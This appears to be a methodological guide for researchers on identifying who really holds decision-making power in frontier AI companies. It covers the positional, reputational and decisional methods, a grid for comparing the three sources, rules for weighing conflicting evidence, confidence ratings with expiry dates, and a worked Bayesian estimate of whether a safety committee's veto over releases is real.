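Reading the documents, collecting the accounts and reconstructing the decision gives a researcher three lists of names, which will rarely match. Someone who appears on only one list may have hidden power, or the methods may measure different things. Several studies that applied more than one method to the same population show how much disagreement is normal.

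### How far the methods agree

Franz Urban Pappi (1984) compared people's reputation for power in a medium-sized West German city with how central they were in the local communication network. Hoffmann-Lange reports a correlation of 0.43, which means that either measure accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other. The reputational method identified a few key decision-makers, while the decisional method identified a larger and more varied group. People in formal leadership posts were the most central actors under the decisional method but not under the reputational one, which gives some support to starting with the documents.

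Hicks, Traag and Reinanda (2015), in *Old Questions, New Techniques*, found less agreement. They used software to extract names from 19,604 newspaper articles about Indonesia in 2008, and kept people who often appeared in the same sentence as other prominent people. After removing errors, foreigners and others who didn't belong, they had 815 names. They compared these with 1,178 holders of senior positions, including ministers, legislators, judges, military commanders and the 50 richest business people. Only 263 (22%) of the position holders were among the newspaper names.

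That figure overstates the disagreement. The lists differ in length, so the overlap could not have exceeded 69% even if all 815 people had held a listed position. The overlap also varied widely between posts. The newspaper list included every cabinet member and 66% of regional governors, but only 14% of legislators. Hicks and colleagues think this reflects Indonesian politics, in which a few party leaders leave ordinary legislators with little say. *Identification of Minority Community Leadership for Involvement in Transportation Project Planning* (Guseman and Hall, 1977) describes a similar pattern, in which the three classic methods seldom produce identical lists but usually agree substantially on the top leaders.

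Some of this agreement may reflect how the sources choose whom to cover rather than who holds power. Journalists often have to quote officials, so a minister appears in the newspapers partly because he is a minister. Press coverage of AI chief executives has the same problem.

Other researchers found more overlap than the Indonesian study did. Lal (1980), cited by Hicks and colleagues, tested all three methods in an Indian community and found 55% of his position-holders on the decisional list and 49% on the reputational one. In Hoffmann-Lange's 1987 study of West Germany, about a third of the national position-holders also appeared in a network she built from survey answers.

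These percentages are the share of position-holders who seem influential. John Higley and colleagues (1991) studied how many influential people hold positions. They asked senior position-holders in the United States, Australia and West Germany whom they regularly dealt with on the policy issue that had occupied them most in the past year. According to Hoffmann-Lange, most of the people named also held elite positions. The two results are compatible, because most influential people can hold senior posts even if many senior posts bring little influence. An outsider studying an AI company should therefore expect influential people to have titles, without assuming that everyone with a title is influential.

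Higley's respondents all held senior posts, so they may have known mainly people like themselves. In an earlier Australian study, he found that his list of positions had missed few influential people, and that most of those it missed were judges and second-tier civil servants. A researcher with a list of AI executives might therefore look next at their deputies.

The choice of method can also affect the conclusion. *Who Rules in Local Communities* (Rice, 1982) recounts that Floyd Hunter found a small elite running Atlanta, while Kent Jennings later traced decisions there and found power spread among competing groups. Atlanta may have changed between the two studies. But John Walton, who reviewed 33 studies of 55 communities in 1966, concluded that researchers' discipline tended to determine their method, and their method tended to determine the kind of power structure they found. However,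 when L. Vaughn Blankenship used both the reputational and decisional methods in two small New York communities, the results overlapped considerably, so some of the disagreement in the older debate may have come from the researchers' expectations.

Knoke's *Networks of Elite Structure and Decision Making* (1993) describes researchers who combine all three kinds of measure. Anyone doing this should choose the methods, and decide how many mentions put a person on a list, before collecting any names.

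### What carries over to a company

In 1971, Given and Mitchell published a comparison of two small towns in rural Ohio, which they called Riverview and Newtown. They asked well-informed residents who could make things happen there or stop them. In Riverview, 18 respondents largely agreed. Six people received at least four mentions each, and nobody else received more than two. These six had influence across business, civic organisations, schools and local government, which supported the list. A threshold of nine mentions would have left only three of them, so even a clear result depends partly on which threshold the researcher chooses.

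The method did worse in Newtown, where outside companies and temporary committees made many of the decisions. Respondents knew that one processing company was important but couldn't identify anyone in it who made its decisions. Two of the people they mentioned most often no longer seemed to be active. Several committee members seemed influential but worked out of public view, and only one of them made the list. Given and Mitchell concluded that reputations lag behind both gains and losses of power.

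A frontier AI company resembles Newtown more than Riverview because it depends on outside suppliers, sets up new teams after incidents and often changes its senior staff. Former employees may keep naming an executive who lost control of the chips a year ago. The researcher should ask when each informant last saw the executive they name influence a decision, and give old examples less weight when the question is who has power now.

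Companies are easier to study than countries in one respect, because colleagues can often describe who influences whom. But those colleagues may not be able to compare their company with others. A review on adambrown.info makes this objection to a survey of American state legislators, who had no basis for comparing their own leaders' strength with that of leaders in other legislatures. Likewise, an engineer who has worked only at Anthropic may know who can delay a release there, but not whether its trust is stronger than OpenAI's safety committee.

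The older studies give good reason to expect more agreement about the chief executive than about the people two levels down, but their percentages don't apply here. If only ten people had any part in a release, one mistaken name would change the overlap by ten percentage points.

### Filling in a grid

Guseman and Hall advised highway planners on finding the leaders of neighbourhoods that a new road would affect. They suggested recording which phases of a local project each person took part in, from starting it to carrying it out, and scoring people by the number of phases. The record is a good idea, but the score is a poor measure of power because an assistant who attended every meeting would get the highest score, while someone who appeared once, to veto the project, would score one.

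For an AI decision, the researcher can keep the record as a grid without totalling it. The grid has a row for each person and a column for each of the four steps: initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. If the evidence identifies an organisation but no one in it, as with Newtown's processing company, the researcher gives the organisation a row until they find a name.

The researcher fills in three copies separately:

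1. **Positions.** This copy shows who held a formal right at each step, under the rules in force on the day of the decision.
2. **Accounts.** This copy shows who claimed a part in each step and whom others credited, using the coding sheets for statements.
3. **Reconstruction.** This copy shows who acted at each step, according to the dated timeline.

Ideally, a different person fills in each copy, because a researcher who has just read that the chief executive must approve every release may interpret "we decided" as "she approved it". Someone working alone should finish and date one copy before starting the next. Every entry needs a source and a date, and a blank means only that the researcher has no evidence.

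The copies can then go into one table. This example describes an invented release, with P for positions, A for accounts and R for reconstruction.

| | Initiation | Ratification | Implementation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product | P, A, R | | | |
| Chief executive | A | P, A, R | | |
| Safety officer | | P | | |
| Evaluation lead | | R | | |
| Head of infrastructure | | | P, R | |
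| Board committee | | | | P |

All three sources agree that the head of product proposed the launch and that the chief executive approved it. The chief executive told an interviewer that the launch was her idea, but the only dated proposal came from the head of product. The safety officer shared the right to approve the release, yet no witness mentions her and no record shows what she did. The evaluation lead had no formal say, so a researcher who relied only on positions would have missed him, but the launch waited four days until he was satisfied with a test.

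A letter can also be missing because the method is bad at finding some kinds of influence. The evaluation lead has no P because the company's published rules don't mention him, but that isn't evidence that he lacked influence.

### When the sources conflict

Most of the patterns in the grid suggest what to write and what to look for next.

| Letters | What to record | What to look for next |
|---|---|---|
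| P only | A formal right, with its use unknown | An occasion when the holder disagreed |
| A only | An unconfirmed claim | A dated record, or a witness with different interests |
| R only | Influence on this decision without a known formal right | Whether it happened again, and who allowed it |
| P and A | A formal right and a claimed part, unconfirmed by records | Minutes, messages or a signed approval |
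| P and R | A formal right that the holder used | Why the witnesses left this person out |
| A and R | Possible real authority without a known formal right | Whether the person with the formal right could have reversed the decision |
| P, A and R | A confirmed part in the decision | Whether the outcome would have differed without this person |

Sometimes the sources contradict one another, and the right response depends on what they disagree about.

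If two documents give different rules, the researcher uses the one in force on the day of the decision. A signed contract is better evidence than a company's summary of it. If a witness contradicts a document about who had the right to decide, the researcher normally follows the document, unless the witness can point to an amendment. If accounts of what happened conflict, a private message from that day is usually better evidence than a later memory or a press release from the same day.

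Two witnesses who contradict each other may be describing different steps in a decision, so the researcher should check this first. If they disagree about the same event, the researcher should look for a record of it or a third person who was there. If neither can be found, the finding should report both versions rather than a compromise that neither witness described.

Conflicting evidence is most informative when it comes from two different decisions. For example, a committee may have stopped a small release in March but failed to stop a large one in September. Its power may depend on how much money is at stake, or someone may have weakened it over the summer. Until there is evidence for one explanation, the researcher should record the two decisions separately rather than combine them into a finding that the committee has a partial veto.

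### Confidence and expiry

A finding should give separate confidence levels for formal and real authority, because a signed agreement can make it nearly certain who has formal authority while leaving doubt about who has real authority.

A workable way to rate confidence in a finding is to estimate its probability and then see how far that falls when the weakest assumption changes. Confidence is high if the probability stays above 85%, moderate if it stays above 60%, and low otherwise. Publishing the thresholds in advance matters more than their exact values. It also makes sense to withhold a "high" rating from findings about real authority until the researcher has reconstructed at least one decision in which people wanted different outcomes.

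Findings about who currently has the power to decide need an expiry date, because that can change. If Howard Lutnick signed the order on Fable in June, that will always be true, so a finding that he signed it doesn't need an expiry date, though new evidence could overturn it.

Staff turnover gives a rough guide to how long a finding stays reliable. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that a particular officer can stop a release, and 30% of such posts change hands each year. The chance that the officer is still in the post after six months is about 84%. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.84 gives about 75% confidence that the finding still holds, so six months is a reasonable limit for a finding that started out strong. The calculation assumes that the finding fails if the officer leaves, although a successor might have the same power.

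A finding should expire early if the company revises its safety framework or charter, if it reorganises the teams involved, or if anyone named in the finding leaves. A finding about compute should also expire when the company signs a large new supply contract.

### Can a safety committee really stop a release?

Suppose a company's safety committee has a written right to halt releases, as OpenAI's does. Whether that right gives the committee real power depends on whether the company would obey a halt that the chief executive opposed. This example is illustrative and does not assess OpenAI's committee.

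Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change the researcher's estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the right is real divided by the probability that it is empty:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | real) ÷ P(evidence | empty)

The last part of the formula is the probability of the evidence in one case divided by its probability in the other. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays the same.

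| Evidence | Ratio, real to empty | Odds | Probability that the right is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written powers | Starting point | 1.50 | 60% |
| Ten releases with no known stop | 0.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| The chair calls the power real | 1.05 | 0.79 | 44% |
| A documented delay at the committee's request | 10 | 7.88 | 89% |

The researcher has read the committee's powers and found them clear, but she knows that OpenAI's directors also had a clear right in 2023 and could not make their decision last. She judges there is a 60% chance that the committee's right would hold in practice, so the starting odds are 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5.

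She then finds ten releases, none of which the committee is known to have stopped. She would expect this record if the right is empty, but the right might also be real and the committee had no reason to use it. She judges the record twice as likely if the right is empty, which halves the odds that it is real to 0.75. She converts these odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, which gives 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = 43%.

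The factor of two covers all ten releases together. She would get roughly this factor if a committee with real power had a 7% chance of making a publicly known stop at each release, because the chance of ten releases without one would then be about half. Halving the odds once for each release would take her estimate below 1%, which would make sense only if she expected a committee with real power to stop about every second release.

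The chair's statement that the committee's power is real is only weak evidence. He might well say this if it were true, but he might also sincerely believe it if nobody had tested the power, and he has reason to defend his committee either way. Suppose there is an 84% chance he would say this if the power is real and an 80% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.05, which raises the estimated probability that the power is real from 43% to 44%.

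Next, the researcher obtains a dated message showing that the committee asked for two more weeks of testing before an eleventh release and the company postponed the launch. She puts the chance of finding such a record at 20% if the power is real and 2% if it is empty, a ratio of ten to one. The odds that the power is real rise to 7.88, and the probability to 89%. She sets the ratio no higher because a chief executive might grant a short delay to avoid an argument and still refuse to obey a halt.

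She checks that the delay concerns an eleventh release so that she doesn't count the same event twice. If it had affected one of the original ten, she would have to reconsider how well the record of those ten releases supported the idea that the committee never intervened.

#### Changing one assumption

The ratio of ten is the weakest assumption, because it depends on whether the chief executive wanted to launch on the original date. Suppose the product team was already two weeks late. The company then lost nothing by delaying, and the delay might be only twice as likely if the power is real as if it is not. The final estimate would fall from 89% to 61%. By the convention above, her confidence is moderate.

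Changing the starting point makes less difference. If she had begun at 40% instead of 60% and kept the ratio of ten, she would have finished at 78%. So she will learn more by finding out what the chief executive wanted that week than by rereading the committee's charter.

She could write the finding like this:

> The committee had a written right to halt the release. It could probably have done so against the chief executive's wishes (61–89%, moderate confidence). This estimate is based mainly on one two-week delay and expires in six months, or earlier if the committee's chair or written powers change.

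The range covers only one uncertain assumption, so the finding should list the others and state what evidence would lower the estimate. For example, the estimate would fall from 89% to 28% if a later release went ahead despite the committee's formal order to halt it, assuming this is 20 times more likely if the committee's power exists only on paper than if it is real.

### Common errors

#### Counting one source twice

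Suppose two newspapers report the committee's delay, both relying on the same leaked message. If the researcher treats them as independent and multiplies the odds by ten again, her estimate rises from 89% to 99%. The second newspaper may help confirm that the message is genuine, but it doesn't describe a second delay.

Most accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra's withdrawal come from OpenAI, so they may not be independent of one another. The letters in the grid may also share a source. If a former employee says the safety officer can stop releases, but knows this only from reading the safety framework, his answer adds an A to the grid but no new evidence. The researcher should ask every witness "How do you know?" and group the answers by source before counting them.

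#### Treating silence as proof

The lack of a known stop is evidence against the committee's power only if outsiders would probably have heard of one. OpenAI's committee keeps its proceedings confidential. Suppose a committee with real power had a 50% chance of stopping one of the ten releases, but outsiders had only a 20% chance of learning about it. Outsiders would then have a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% chance of hearing nothing, even if the committee had real power. Ten releases without a known stop would therefore lower the initial 60% only to 57%, rather than 43%.

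If six former employees never mention the safety officer in interviews, they may think she had no influence, or the researcher may have asked only about the chief executive. Asking them directly what the safety officer did makes their answers much more informative.

#### Naming one controller where several people hold vetoes

If a release needs the consent of the chief executive, a safety officer and a board committee, any of the three can block it, but none can launch it alone. By the Banzhaf index, they have equal formal power (25% each). A finding that named only one of them as the controller would leave out the other two vetoes.

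People who each hold a veto may still have unequal power, depending on how they relate to one another. According to Rice, the political scientist Raymond Wolfinger criticised reputational studies for listing leaders without establishing whether they were allies or enemies. Three veto holders who always follow the chief executive are a much weaker check than three who sometimes disagree. The researcher should therefore look for occasions when one of them refused although the others wanted to go ahead.

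The finding should list separately everyone who could have stopped the release and everyone who had to approve it. The chief executive may have approved the release without controlling releases in general.
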